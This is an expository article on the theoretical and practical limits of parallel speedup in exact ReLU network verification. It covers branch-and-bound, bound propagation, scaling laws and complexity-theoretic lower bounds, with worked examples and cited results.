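# Limits on Parallel Speedup in Exact Neural Network Verification

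## What does an exact verifier compute, and which parts can run at the same time?

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the field of computer science that mathematically proves what programs will do. A verifier takes a trained network, a region of inputs, and a requirement on the outputs, and tries to prove that the network meets the requirement on every input in the region. For example, the region might contain every image that differs from a photograph by a barely visible amount per pixel. There are far too many of these images to test one at a time, so a verifier has to reason about all of them together.

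Given enough time, an exact verifier, more often called a complete verifier in the literature, either proves the requirement or returns an input that breaks it. That can take more than an hour. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) allowed an earlier complete verifier an hour per query, and it ran out of time on half the queries for one of their image classifiers. Sharing the work among many processors is the obvious remedy, and how much it helps depends on what the verifier computes and in what order.

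### The query

Most of this research concerns ReLU networks. Each hidden neuron computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive, the neuron is on, or active, and outputs z; if z is negative, it is off and outputs zero. Verification is difficult because the phase (on or off) of each neuron is not known. If every phase were fixed, the whole network would be a single linear function, which is easy to analyse.

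A verification query consists of a network f, an input region C and a property of the outputs. Xu and colleagues write the standard form as

f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in C,

since a verifier can usually fold the property into the network's last layer. For an image classifier, f might be the score of the right label minus the score of a wrong one, and C a small box around one image; a proof then guarantees that no change within the box makes the wrong label win. A counterexample is an input in C with f(x) < 0. Researchers who come from constraint solving turn the question round and ask whether a bad input exists. They call the query satisfiable (SAT) if one does, and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) if the network is safe, and many result tables use those labels.

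Proving the property means showing that the minimum of f over C is not negative. An incomplete verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on that minimum, usually fast, and stops. If the bound is at least zero, the property holds. If the bound is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the true minimum may be well above the bound. A complete verifier then continues, and the standard method is branch-and-bound, which splits the query into subproblems, bounds each one separately, and keeps splitting those whose bounds are still too loose.

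### Branch-and-bound on two neurons

Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons with sums z₁ = 2x₁ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The output is

y = −ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

The first property, that y stays above −0.5, does not hold. The input (0.3, 0.7) turns the first neuron on and the second off, and gives y = −0.6. Anyone can confirm this counterexample by running the network once.

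The property y ≤ 0.6 is true, since y never exceeds 0, but a verifier still has to prove it. It starts by computing ranges over the whole region, where z₁ lies between −2 and 2, and z₂ between −2 and 1. Both ranges include positive and negative values, so both neurons are unstable, meaning their bounds allow them to be on or off.

The verifier replaces each unstable neuron by straight lines that enclose it. Above the second neuron runs the line from (−2, 0) to (1, 1), so ReLU(z₂) ≤ (z₂ + 2)/3. Below the first runs a line αz₁, valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. Together they give

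y ≤ −2αx₁ + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/3.

The number α is a slope variable. Larger networks have one for every unstable neuron, and verifiers tune them by gradient steps. The right-hand side is linear in the inputs, so it is largest at a corner of the region. Its maximum is 1 when α = 0 and 7/3 when α = 1. The best choice, α = 1/6, cancels x₁ and gives a maximum of 2/3. This is the root bound, meaning the bound before any split. It is too loose to prove y ≤ 0.6, and it does not give a counterexample because no input in the region produces an output of 2/3.

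So the verifier splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is off, then x₁ ≤ 0, so z₂ ≤ 0, the second neuron is also off, and y is exactly 0. If the first neuron is on, x₁ lies between 0 and 1, the neuron's output is exactly 2x₁, and the range of z₂ shrinks to between −1 and 1. The linear upper bound on the second neuron's output is now (z₂ + 1)/2, which gives y ≤ 1/2 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, at most 1/2. These bounds prove both subproblems, so the proof is complete after three bound computations.

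A stricter property, y ≤ 0.4, needs one more split:

| Subproblem | Range of z₁ | Range of z₂ | Upper bound on y | Closed for y ≤ 0.6 | Closed for y ≤ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | −2 to 2 | −2 to 1 | 0.667 | no | no |
| Neuron 1 off | −2 to 0 | −2 to 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Neuron 1 on | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | 0 to 2 | −1 to 0 | 0 | not needed | yes |
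| Both on | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 | not needed | yes |

The subproblems form a tree, and its size depends on the property as well as on the network. It also depends on which neuron the verifier splits first. For the query about −0.5, Swisa and Katz point out that splitting on neuron 1 disposes of half the tree at once, since y = 0 throughout the off half. Splitting on neuron 2 first leaves neuron 1 undecided wherever neuron 2 is off. (They count the other half as undecided too, but there x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, which already forces neuron 1 on.)

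The two common methods are splitting on a neuron's phase and cutting the input region. In the toy network, cutting x₁ at 0 happens to have the same effect as splitting neuron 1. Cutting x₂ at 0.5 fixes neither neuron, but it narrows the range of z₂ enough to give upper bounds of 0.6 and 0.3, which are just tight enough to prove y ≤ 0.6.

Input splitting works well when there are few inputs. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) compared input splitting with phase splitting in Marabou, an open-source complete verifier, using eight processor cores and allowing an hour per query. On ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, input splitting solved 175 of 180 queries and phase splitting solved 170. On digit classifiers with 784 inputs, input splitting solved 97 of 300 queries and phase splitting solved 203.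 Marabou's ordinary search solved 151 of those 300 on a single core, more than input splitting solved on eight. When there are hundreds of inputs, halving the range of one input fixes the phase of very few neurons.

### Engines for computing a bound

The hand calculation used one kind of relaxation. Verifiers differ considerably in how they bound a subproblem, and the bounding method largely determines what hardware they can use.

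Marabou builds on the simplex method, an algorithm for solving systems of linear constraints. It first ignores the ReLUs and looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, then repairs the ReLUs that those values violate. If it has to repair the same ReLU too often, it splits on that neuron. Other verifiers hand each subproblem to a linear-programming solver, which finds the best bound that the straight-line relaxation permits (2/3 at the root of the toy network).

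Mixed-integer solvers encode each unstable neuron exactly with a variable that must be 0 or 1, and run their own branch-and-bound search. Other tools work through the network layer by layer, computing a geometric shape that encloses all the values each layer can reach.

Bound propagation passes linear inequalities backward from the output to the input, as the toy calculation did when it substituted the lines into y. The operations are mostly matrix multiplications, as in running or training a network, so they suit a GPU, a processor that does thousands of simple arithmetic operations at once. Xu and colleagues say bound propagation is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program, even when the slopes are tuned.

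Their version is fast, but plain bound propagation treats a split neuron as on or off and drops the condition that the split placed on the inputs. In the toy network, switching neuron 1 off while still letting x₁ range up to 1 gives an upper bound of 1, which is worse than the root bound. Xu and colleagues proved that branch-and-bound with this engine alone is not complete, because it can fail to detect that two splits contradict each other. They restored completeness by calling a linear-programming solver when the search stalls. A later method, β-CROWN, includes the split conditions in the propagation through extra multipliers, as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) explain in *Closing the Loop*.

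The leading design now combines bound propagation on a GPU with branch-and-bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the field's annual competition, lists thirteen tools, ten of which ran on a machine with a GPU. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses this design and switches to a mixed-integer solver for some smaller networks.

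### Where the work divides

Separate queries are the easiest work to divide among machines. The 2026 competition had 3,618 of them, with time limits totaling 147.5 hours. A laboratory with 3,618 machines could run them all at once and have every answer when the slowest query finished. Each query would still take as long to run, so this kind of parallelism doesn't help someone waiting on one hard proof.

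Within a query, the subproblems can run side by side. In the toy tree, nobody needs the bound for "neuron 1 off" in order to compute the one for "neuron 1 on". Wu and colleagues built their parallel version of Marabou on this independence:

- The program first cuts the query into as many subproblems as there are processors and puts them in a queue.
- Each worker (a processor core, GPU or cloud process that handles subproblems) takes one from the queue and tries to solve it within a time budget.
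- If the budget runs out, the program cuts that subproblem into four, returns the pieces to the queue and gives each a budget 1.5 times as long.
- The search ends when a worker finds a counterexample or the queue is empty.

An attempt that times out is largely wasted, but Wu and colleagues prove that fewer than a quarter of the attempts on an unsatisfiable query can time out.

Because the subproblems are independent, a GPU can process many of them at once. Xu and colleagues select a batch of subproblems, split them, and bound the resulting pieces in one pass. They used a batch size of 400 for the smallest of their three networks and 200 for the others. Some programs also run a quick search for counterexamples alongside the proof. Agate, a newcomer to the 2026 competition, ran both at once on the GPU.

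Finally, parts of a single bound computation can run in parallel. Multiplying by one layer's weight matrix involves many independent multiplications, which a GPU spreads over its cores, but the computation must still go through the layers in order. Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, splits the matrices across several GPUs, mainly to verify networks whose matrices do not fit in one GPU's memory.

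Parallelism can shorten a single hard query only by running its subproblems at the same time or by dividing the work inside a bound computation. These two approaches compete for the same hardware. A wide layer may keep a GPU busy with one subproblem, but a small network needs a large batch of subproblems to fill the GPU.

### Speedup, work and critical path

Speedup is the time one worker takes on a query divided by the time several workers take on the same query. Efficiency is the speedup divided by the number of workers. If eight workers finish a query in a quarter of the time one worker takes, the speedup is 4 and the efficiency is 50%.

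Two quantities limit the speedup. The total work, T₁, is the time one worker needs for everything. The critical path, T∞, is the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Blumofe (2006), in lecture slides on scheduling, gives the basic bounds on the best possible time T_P with P workers:

T_P ≥ T₁/P and T_P ≥ T∞, while T_P ≤ T₁/P + T∞.

The lower bounds hold because a worker does at most one step at a time and no step can start before its predecessors finish. A scheduler that never leaves a worker idle while a step is ready stays within the upper bound.

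If each bound computation counts as one indivisible step, the toy query with y ≤ 0.4 has 5 steps of work and a critical path of 3 steps, which runs from the root through "neuron 1 on" to either of its children. Two workers finish in three steps, a speedup of 5/3, and a hundred workers also need three. Larger searches have far more work to divide among workers. Xu and colleagues counted an average of 96,755 branches on their hardest set of queries for the smallest network, and a perfectly balanced binary tree of that size would be only 17 levels deep.

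Real trees are lopsided, and that costs time even when the total work stays the same. Wu and colleagues give the example of two possible splits of one query. The first produces subproblems that take 10 and 300 seconds, the second produces subproblems that take 150 and 160. Either way the work is 310 seconds. With two workers the first split takes 300 seconds, a speedup of 1.03, and the second takes 160, a speedup of 1.94. (Cutting the 300-second piece again would help, which is the reason for the time budgets in Marabou's queue.)

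Amdahl's law is a coarser version of the same limit. Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a program that only one processor can work on eventually dominates. If that part takes a share s of the single-processor time, and the rest divides perfectly among N processors, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

Suppose a verifier running on a single worker spends 1% of its time on steps that cannot be run in parallel, such as loading the network and preparing the query. With 1,024 workers the speedup is 91, an efficiency of about 9%, and the speedup cannot exceed 100 however many workers are added. This calculation assumes that the total work is fixed, which branch-and-bound does not guarantee, because several workers may visit subproblems in a different order than one worker would and so process more or fewer of them.

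Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected to a different assumption, that people run the same problem on a bigger machine. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories ran bigger problems on bigger machines. When they doubled the processors, they doubled the detail of a physical simulation, and the serial part hardly grew. If the serial part takes 1% of the time on the parallel machine, the scaled speedup with 1,024 processors is 0.01 + 0.99 × 1,024, or about 1,014. Three of their simulations reached scaled speedups between 1,016 and 1,021.

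Parallel programmers therefore run two kinds of test. A fixed-size test, or strong scaling, adds workers to an unchanged problem and measures how much sooner it finishes. A growing-size test, or weak scaling, enlarges the problem in proportion to the number of workers and checks whether the running time stays the same. Someone who needs a proof about a particular network has a fixed-size problem, so Gustafson's argument, which assumes that the problem grows with the machine, doesn't apply. The growing-size test is relevant to how much larger a query a bigger machine could handle in the same time. Extra workers increase the feasible problem size less in verification than in physical simulation, because the number of subproblems can double with each additional unstable neuron. A thousand times more work may therefore correspond to a network that is hardly larger.

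## How much harder a query can a thousand times more workers solve?

How much extra workers help depends on how quickly the number of subproblems grows. Suppose that a query with U unstable neurons needs about b^U subproblems and that bounding one of them takes c seconds. Then p workers at efficiency E need

T = c·b^U / (pE)

seconds. For a fixed deadline T, the largest solvable query has

U = log(T·p·E/c) / log b

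unstable neurons. Multiplying the number of workers by k, with E and c unchanged, therefore raises U by

ΔU = log k / log b.

The deadline has dropped out of the result, and so has the size of the original query.

| Growth rate b | Extra unstable neurons, 10 times more workers | 1,000 times more | 1,000,000 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 17 | 34 |
| 1.1 | 24 | 72 | 145 |
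| 1.01 | 231 | 694 | 1,388 |

If every unstable neuron doubles the tree, a thousand times more workers can handle about ten more neurons. That is a 50% increase for a query with 20 unstable neurons, but only 0.5% for one with 2,000. Using a million times more workers instead doubles the gain, whereas lowering b, the factor by which each unstable neuron multiplies the tree, from 1.1 to 1.01 raises it almost tenfold.

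Poor efficiency also reduces the gain less than proportionally. If the large cluster runs at a tenth of the small one's efficiency, k is effectively 100 instead of 1,000, and the gain at b = 1.1 falls by a third, from 72 neurons to 48.

### What U and b measure

U excludes every neuron whose phase the bounds already settle, and in a trained network that can be nearly all of them. The classic evidence comes from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017). They ran a mixed-integer solver on queries about image classifiers, with eight processor cores and a limit of 1,200 seconds per query. Some of the networks were trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case error (certified training), and others were trained on altered images found by an attack (adversarial training).

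| Network | All ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (mean) | Mean time, seconds | Mean subproblems | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.52 | 1.9 | 1.005 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 135.74 | 750 | 1.012 |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46.33 | 8.2 | 1.007 |
| Two layers of 200, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 3.69 | 87 | 1.084 |
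| One layer of 500, certified training | 500 | 298 | 312.43 | 4,641 | 1.029 |
| Residual network, certified training | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15.23 | 41 | 1.002 |

The first two networks have identical architectures, but the second took 39 times as long. (Tjeng and colleagues write "two orders of magnitude", which overstates their averages.) The large convolutional network has ten times as many ReLUs as the second network but fewer unstable ones, and it took a third as long.

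The number of unstable neurons only partly explains the differences in time. The slowest network in the table has 298, while the residual network has 1,906 and took 15 seconds. Tjeng and colleagues found that time also depended on how many wrong labels the initial bounds could rule out. The bounds could rule out none for the slowest network and an average of 6.9 out of nine for the residual network.

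The last column is the value of b that turns each row's U into its mean number of subproblems. All six values are far below 2, but they are too optimistic for planning hardware purchases because the averages include many queries that the solver settled without branching, which don't need a cluster. For the network with two layers of 200 neurons, the median query needed no branching and the hardest needed 103,481 subproblems. If that hardest query had the average 55 unstable neurons, its b was about 1.23, and a thousand times more workers could handle 33 more unstable neurons, instead of the 85 calculated from the average.

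Recorded search sizes also understate the work needed when the solver runs out of time, which happened on 16% of queries for the network with one layer of 500 neurons. The largest recorded search for that network had 29,887 subproblems, which gives a b of about 1.035 with 298 unstable neurons. If that search had needed a thousand times as many subproblems, b would be about 1.06, and a thousand times more workers could handle only about 120 additional unstable neurons instead of about 200.

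A more basic problem with estimating b from a single query is that the formula needs to reflect how much one more unstable neuron enlarges the search tree. Hundreds of unstable neurons may be harmless because the root bound is tight enough without splitting them, but the next few may each double the tree. A usable b therefore requires fitting the subproblem counts of many queries with different values of U. Even then, it may not hold for deeper networks, since loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in every later layer.

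The growth rate depends on the verifier as much as on the network. Verifiers tighten bounds after each split to limit the growth of the tree (*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, 2026). When Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds for their first network without restricting the inputs to the region around the image, the mean number of subproblems rose from 1.9 to 650.

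### The worst case

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) gives the usual worst-case count. If each of U unstable neurons has K linear pieces, there are at most K^U ways to choose one piece per neuron, or 2^U for ReLUs. With 100 unstable ReLUs, a million workers that each closed one subproblem per microsecond would need about 40 billion years to close all 2^100.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the worst-case running time of a verifier that branches on pieces is at least proportional to c·K^U, and that settling ΔU neurons without a split reduces it by a factor of K^ΔU. By this estimate, a tighter bound that settles ten ReLUs saves as much time as using 1,024 workers. But an upper limit on the number of patterns doesn't by itself prove that a verifier has to visit them all, so the argument that exponential work is unavoidable rests on complexity theory.

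Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and the counterexample is the certificate. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that an algorithm that solved one in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input size) would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP.

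The proof translates 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into a verification query. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in the original proof and repaired them. The part of the network meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 accepted every value in between. Katz and colleagues also had not shown that a satisfiable query always has a counterexample with a short description.

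For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the repaired network takes n inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

y = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ),

where sⱼ adds up the three terms of clause j, counting x for a plain variable and 1 − x for a negated one. Each bracket equals the distance of xᵢ from ½, so it reaches its maximum of ½ only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" subtracts ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃). With inputs of 0 and 1, this term is 1 for the one assignment that violates the clause (false, true, false) and 0 for the other seven. The output therefore reaches n/2 exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula. The root bound gives no information about which formulas are satisfiable: with every input at ½, the straight-line relaxation permits an output of n/2 whatever the clauses are.

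Exact verification is NP-complete, so polynomially many workers cannot solve every query in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. A search that p workers finish in T steps takes one worker at most about pT steps. If p and T both grew polynomially with the size of the network, so would pT, and every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time algorithm. Exponentially many workers would be enough, since 2^U of them could each take one phase pattern and solve a single linear program.

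This argument does not show how quickly the work grows. If the work grew like 2^√U, for example, it would not be polynomial, but extra workers would help much more. The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, rules that out. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) time, where the exponent grows more slowly than n.

Applying the hypothesis to verification requires a translation that doesn't greatly enlarge the problem. Sälzer and Lange's network has 2n + m ReLUs, all unstable, so U is linear in the size of the formula. A formula can have many more clauses than variables, but by the sparsification lemma it is enough to consider formulas in which m is proportional to n, which makes U proportional to n too. Under the hypothesis, no exact verifier can handle all such networks in 2^o(U) time, so the gain from extra workers is logarithmic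 in the worst case for every exact algorithm.

Approximating robustness is also hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, under the same hypothesis, there is some constant a > 0 for which no algorithm running in 2^o(n^a) time can estimate the robustness of every network with n hidden neurons even to within a factor of about ln n.

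None of these results gives a value for b, but for the 3-SAT networks it is well below 2. An output of n/2 is possible only at a corner of the input box, so running the network on all 2^n corners decides the query. With four clauses per variable, U is 6n, so 2^n is about 1.12^U. A thousand times more workers can then handle ten more variables, or 60 more unstable neurons. Even for networks built to be hard, 2^U overstates the work because the phases are far from independent (the two ReLUs for each variable are never both on).

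### Worst cases and trained networks

One objection is that nobody trains a network to encode a logic puzzle. Sälzer and Lange's construction also depends on the output reaching exactly n/2, so a tiny change to one weight could change the answer. If all hard queries depended on such exact values, a little randomness in the weights might make verification easy.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers networks that an adversary picks with weights between −1 and 1, after which random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) shifts every weight and constant. It proves that no exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time on the noisy versions of all such networks, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

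The proof uses a form of 3-SAT in which either some assignment satisfies all m clauses or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. Telling these two cases apart is still NP-hard. Soltanalian translates the formula into a network whose maximum output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment violates. The maximum is at least m/60 above the safety threshold if the formula is satisfiable and at least m/60 below it otherwise. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at a lower rate at this noise level, so the chance that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8).

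An adversary still chooses the network to which the random noise is added. Soltanalian points out that the theorem makes no prediction about networks trained on real data, and that it does not rule out fast algorithms when the number of inputs is fixed or the number of unstable neurons is bounded. The case of bounded unstable neurons follows from Sälzer and Lange's work, since a bounded number of ReLUs has a bounded number of phase patterns.

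Trained networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case. Tjeng and colleagues tested eleven combinations of network and perturbation size, and in nine of them the median query needed no branching. But all eleven networks had training meant to make them robust, and for most of them it directly minimised a bound like the ones verifiers compute, so they are a favourable sample. Even so, some queries in the same experiments produced tens of thousands of subproblems. An engineer therefore can't use complexity theory to predict how hard a particular network will be to verify, or assume from an easy average that the remaining unsolved queries will be easy.

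### Networks with few inputs

Small controllers are an exception to the rule that the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches phase along a hyperplane, and these flat cuts divide the input space into regions where the network is linear. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) notes that m cuts in d dimensions create at most 2^m regions, and also at most on the order of m^d. Fifty neurons have 2^50 phase patterns, or about 10¹⁵, but at most 2.4 million of them can occur if the network has only five inputs.

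*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a complete verification algorithm for deeper networks. The algorithm lists the regions that the first layer creates, cuts each of them with the neurons of the second layer, and continues through the remaining layers. It then solves one linear program per region for each condition on the output. With d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons each, the running time is about n^(hd) times a polynomial in the size of the query. For fixed d and h, this is polynomial in n. The regions within a layer don't depend on one another, so workers can divide them up.

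For this algorithm, extra workers multiply the feasible width instead of adding a fixed number of neurons. If the work is proportional to n^(hd), then k times more workers allow layers that are wider by a factor of

k^(1/(hd)).

A thousand times more workers can handle a single hidden layer about 32 times wider if the network has two inputs, and about four times wider if it has five. With five inputs and six hidden layers, the layers can be only 26% wider. For an image classifier with 784 inputs and one layer of 500 neurons, 2^500 is the smaller of the two limits, so the input dimension does not lower the limit further.

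Froese and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm has a running time in which d affects only the factor multiplying a fixed power of n, even for networks with a single hidden layer. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d, so listing all the regions is essentially optimal in the worst case.

Depth also matters, because the problem is NP-hard even with one input if the number of layers is unlimited. In the proof, the early layers extract the digits of the single input one by one, so one real number can encode as many separate choices as it has digits. The polynomial bound is therefore of much use only if a controller is shallow as well as low-dimensional. For six hidden layers of 50 neurons on five inputs, roughly the size of an ACAS Xu network, the bound on the number of regions is still about 10³⁸. Verifiers can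 solve such queries only because the bounds they compute eliminate huge numbers of regions at once.

### Larger networks also raise the cost of each subproblem

The formula for ΔU kept c fixed, but a larger network has more weights to multiply through and more neurons to bound. If c rises by a factor g, the gain becomes

ΔU = log(k/g) / log b.

Tjeng and colleagues' experiments on the two convolutional networks with certified training give a rough idea of the size of g. For each network, the solver explored at most one subproblem on 99% of the queries, so almost all of the time went into setting up and bounding the query. The larger network has ten times as many ReLUs and took 13 times as long. With g = 13 and b = 1.1, a thousand times more workers let the solver handle 46 more unstable neurons instead of 72.

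Modern verifiers have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, including 800 to 1,600 unstable ones. Recomputing all the intermediate bounds by propagating through the network can take 10 seconds per subproblem. At that rate, a thousand workers finish 360,000 subproblems in an hour, enough for a complete binary tree 17 splits deep. A faster method keeps the old linear inequalities and re-evaluates them on a smaller input box, which takes 0.3 seconds. If its bounds were equally tight, the same workers could reach 22 splits in an hour.

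## Which steps of tightening bounds must wait for earlier ones?

The estimate of 360,000 subproblems an hour assumes that all thousand workers are busy the whole time. They can't all be busy at the start, because a search begins with a single subproblem. Later, a worker may have to wait for a result that another worker has not finished computing. This waiting happens between the layers of the network, between the gradient steps that tune the slope variables, between the levels of the search tree, and between a branch that produces a fact and the branches that could use it.

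### Layers

A verifier needs an unstable neuron's range before it can enclose the neuron between straight lines. It finds the range by treating the neuron as the network's output and passing inequalities back to the input. This backward pass goes through every earlier layer, whose neurons must already have their lines. The verifier therefore has to finish each layer before starting the next.

A backward pass from layer i takes i layer steps. If the network has L layers of weights, counting the output layer, then computing all the intermediate bounds and the output bound takes

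1 + 2 + … + L = L(L + 1)/2

steps in a row. The toy network has two layers of weights and needs three steps, one for the ranges of z₁ and z₂ and two for the output. The deepest network that Xu and colleagues tested has six layers and needs 21. A network with 50 layers needs 1,275, although running it once on an input takes only 50.

No bound has to wait for another in the same layer. In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) point out that the lower and upper bounds of all the neurons in a layer are separate problems, and so are the bounds of different subproblems. Their program solves several hundred of these problems at once on one GPU. They also warn that intermediate bounds can easily become the bottleneck, which is why verifiers usually compute them with a faster method and use the slower one only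 for the output. A verifier can also keep the intermediate bounds fixed after the root, which leaves only L steps per subproblem but loosens the output bound.

The backward pass in bound propagation generally has to go through the layers in order. At each unstable neuron, the verifier uses the upper or the lower line depending on the sign of the coefficient from the layer above, so it cannot start in the middle of the network. Ordinary matrix products can be grouped in any way, which lets a computer multiply a chain of 64 matrices in six rounds by pairing neighbours, but the sign dependence generally rules out this kind of grouping in bound propagation.

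Complexity theory gives some reason to think that no rearrangement of the computation would entirely remove the chain of dependent steps. P-completeness plays the same role for parallel computing as NP-completeness does for computing in general. P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time. NC is the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input size. A P-complete problem is among the hardest in P, in the sense that if it were in NC, every problem in P would be too. Most theorists doubt that NC contains all of P, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

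Kasif (1986), in *On the Parallel Complexity of Some Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, proved that a form of constraint propagation called discrete relaxation is P-complete. Each variable has a list of possible labels, and the procedure deletes a label when some other variable has no compatible label left. Every check involves just two variables, so researchers had assumed that the method was naturally parallel. But one deletion can trigger another. Kasif's proof translates logical rules into such constraints, and one of the examples contains these:

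- Q and S are true.
- R is true if S is.
- P is true if Q and R are.
- T is true if P is.

A computer can derive R straight away, P only after R, and T only after P, however many processors it has.

A short argument extends the conclusion of Kasif's theorem to bound propagation in neural networks. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y" and ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", so a deep enough ReLU network can simulate any logic circuit. If the input region is a single point, every neuron is stable and bound propagation returns exactly the circuit's output. Evaluating a circuit is the standard P-complete problem, so bounding networks of unlimited depth is at least as hard to parallelise.

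The argument depends on the depth growing without limit. For a six-layer network, the chain is 21 steps long whatever the width, and each step is a matrix multiplication, which parallelises very well. P-completeness also makes it unlikely that a problem's running time can shrink to almost nothing, but it doesn't rule out large speedups. A thousand workers might still finish a thousand times faster. Kasif similarly says that discrete relaxation may achieve a full speedup when there are far fewer processors than constraints.

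Practical experience with domain propagation, a related method, supports this. Mixed-integer solvers use it to tighten the ranges of their variables, applying every constraint repeatedly until the ranges stop shrinking. Suppose all variables start with the range 0 to 10, the solver learns x₁ ≤ 1, and the constraints are x₂ ≤ x₁, x₃ ≤ x₂ and so on up to x₁₀₁ ≤ x₁₀₀. A sequential program that takes the constraints in this order lowers every upper bound to 1 in a single round, because each constraint uses the bound just improved by the previous one. A program that handles all the constraints in parallel uses the bounds from the previous round, so it improves only one variable per round and needs 100 rounds.

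Sofranac, Gleixner and Pokutta (2020), in *Accelerating Domain Propagation*, measured how many extra rounds parallel propagation needs on 893 problems from a standard library. The average rose from 3.1 rounds for their sequential program to 4.4 for the parallel one, and the largest increase was a factor of 22. The GPU version also processes every constraint in every round, including those that cannot improve anything, while the sequential version skips some of this work. The GPU version was still around 10 to 20 times faster on reasonably large problems and up to 180 times faster on the most favourable ones.

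Ordinary bound propagation does not need the extra rounds, because a feedforward network fixes the order of the layers in advance. The GPU therefore takes the same L(L + 1)/2 steps as a single core. The extra rounds do matter for mixed-integer solvers and for any verifier that also propagates information back toward the input. For example, fixing a neuron's phase in layer 3 can narrow the ranges in layer 1, which then narrow those in layers 2 and 3 again.

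### Gradient steps

A verifier that tunes its slope variables repeats the bound computation many times. Each gradient step computes a bound and how it changes with each slope, then adjusts the slopes. The next step must wait for the adjusted values. Xu and colleagues take 100 steps at the root and up to 10 for each later subproblem, stopping early if the subproblem is resolved or the bound stops improving. The slopes also affect the intermediate bounds. If the verifier recomputes those at every gradient step, the root of their six-layer network alone takes 100 × 21 = 2,100 consecutive layer steps, plus the gradient computations.

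Workers could try many slopes at once instead. The toy network has only one slope, and the root bound on y is 2/3 + |1/3 − 2α|. Eleven workers trying α = 0, 0.1, ..., 1 would find a bound of 0.733 in one round, close to the best possible 0.667. But a grid with eleven values for each of 100 slopes has 11¹⁰⁰ points, which is too many to try.

Choosing the points more cleverly doesn't help much either, at least in the worst case. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (Diakonikolas and Guzmán, 2018) studies algorithms that minimise a convex function (one with no false minima) by querying K points per round and learning the function's value and gradient at each. Its hard examples are built around the maximum of many linear functions with random directions. However the algorithm chooses its points, each round is very unlikely to reveal more than one new direction, and the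 algorithm has to learn all of them before it can get close to the minimum. For most of the function classes in the paper, the algorithm therefore needs almost as many rounds as it would with one query per round, unless K grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Balkanski and Singer (2018) show in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* that, for convex functions with kinks, polynomially many parallel queries do not speed up convergence for roughly the first n^(1/3) rounds, where n is the number of variables. With 1,000 slope variables, that is about 10 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, which happens to be the number of gradient steps that Xu and colleagues allow per subproblem.

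Neither theorem applies directly to a verifier. Both assume that the algorithm can learn about the function only by querying it, whereas a verifier has all the network's weights. The tuning problem is also not convex when the slopes change the intermediate bounds. The theorems explain why adding parallel guesses is not a general substitute for taking steps in order, but they don't prove that a particular network needs all 100 steps.

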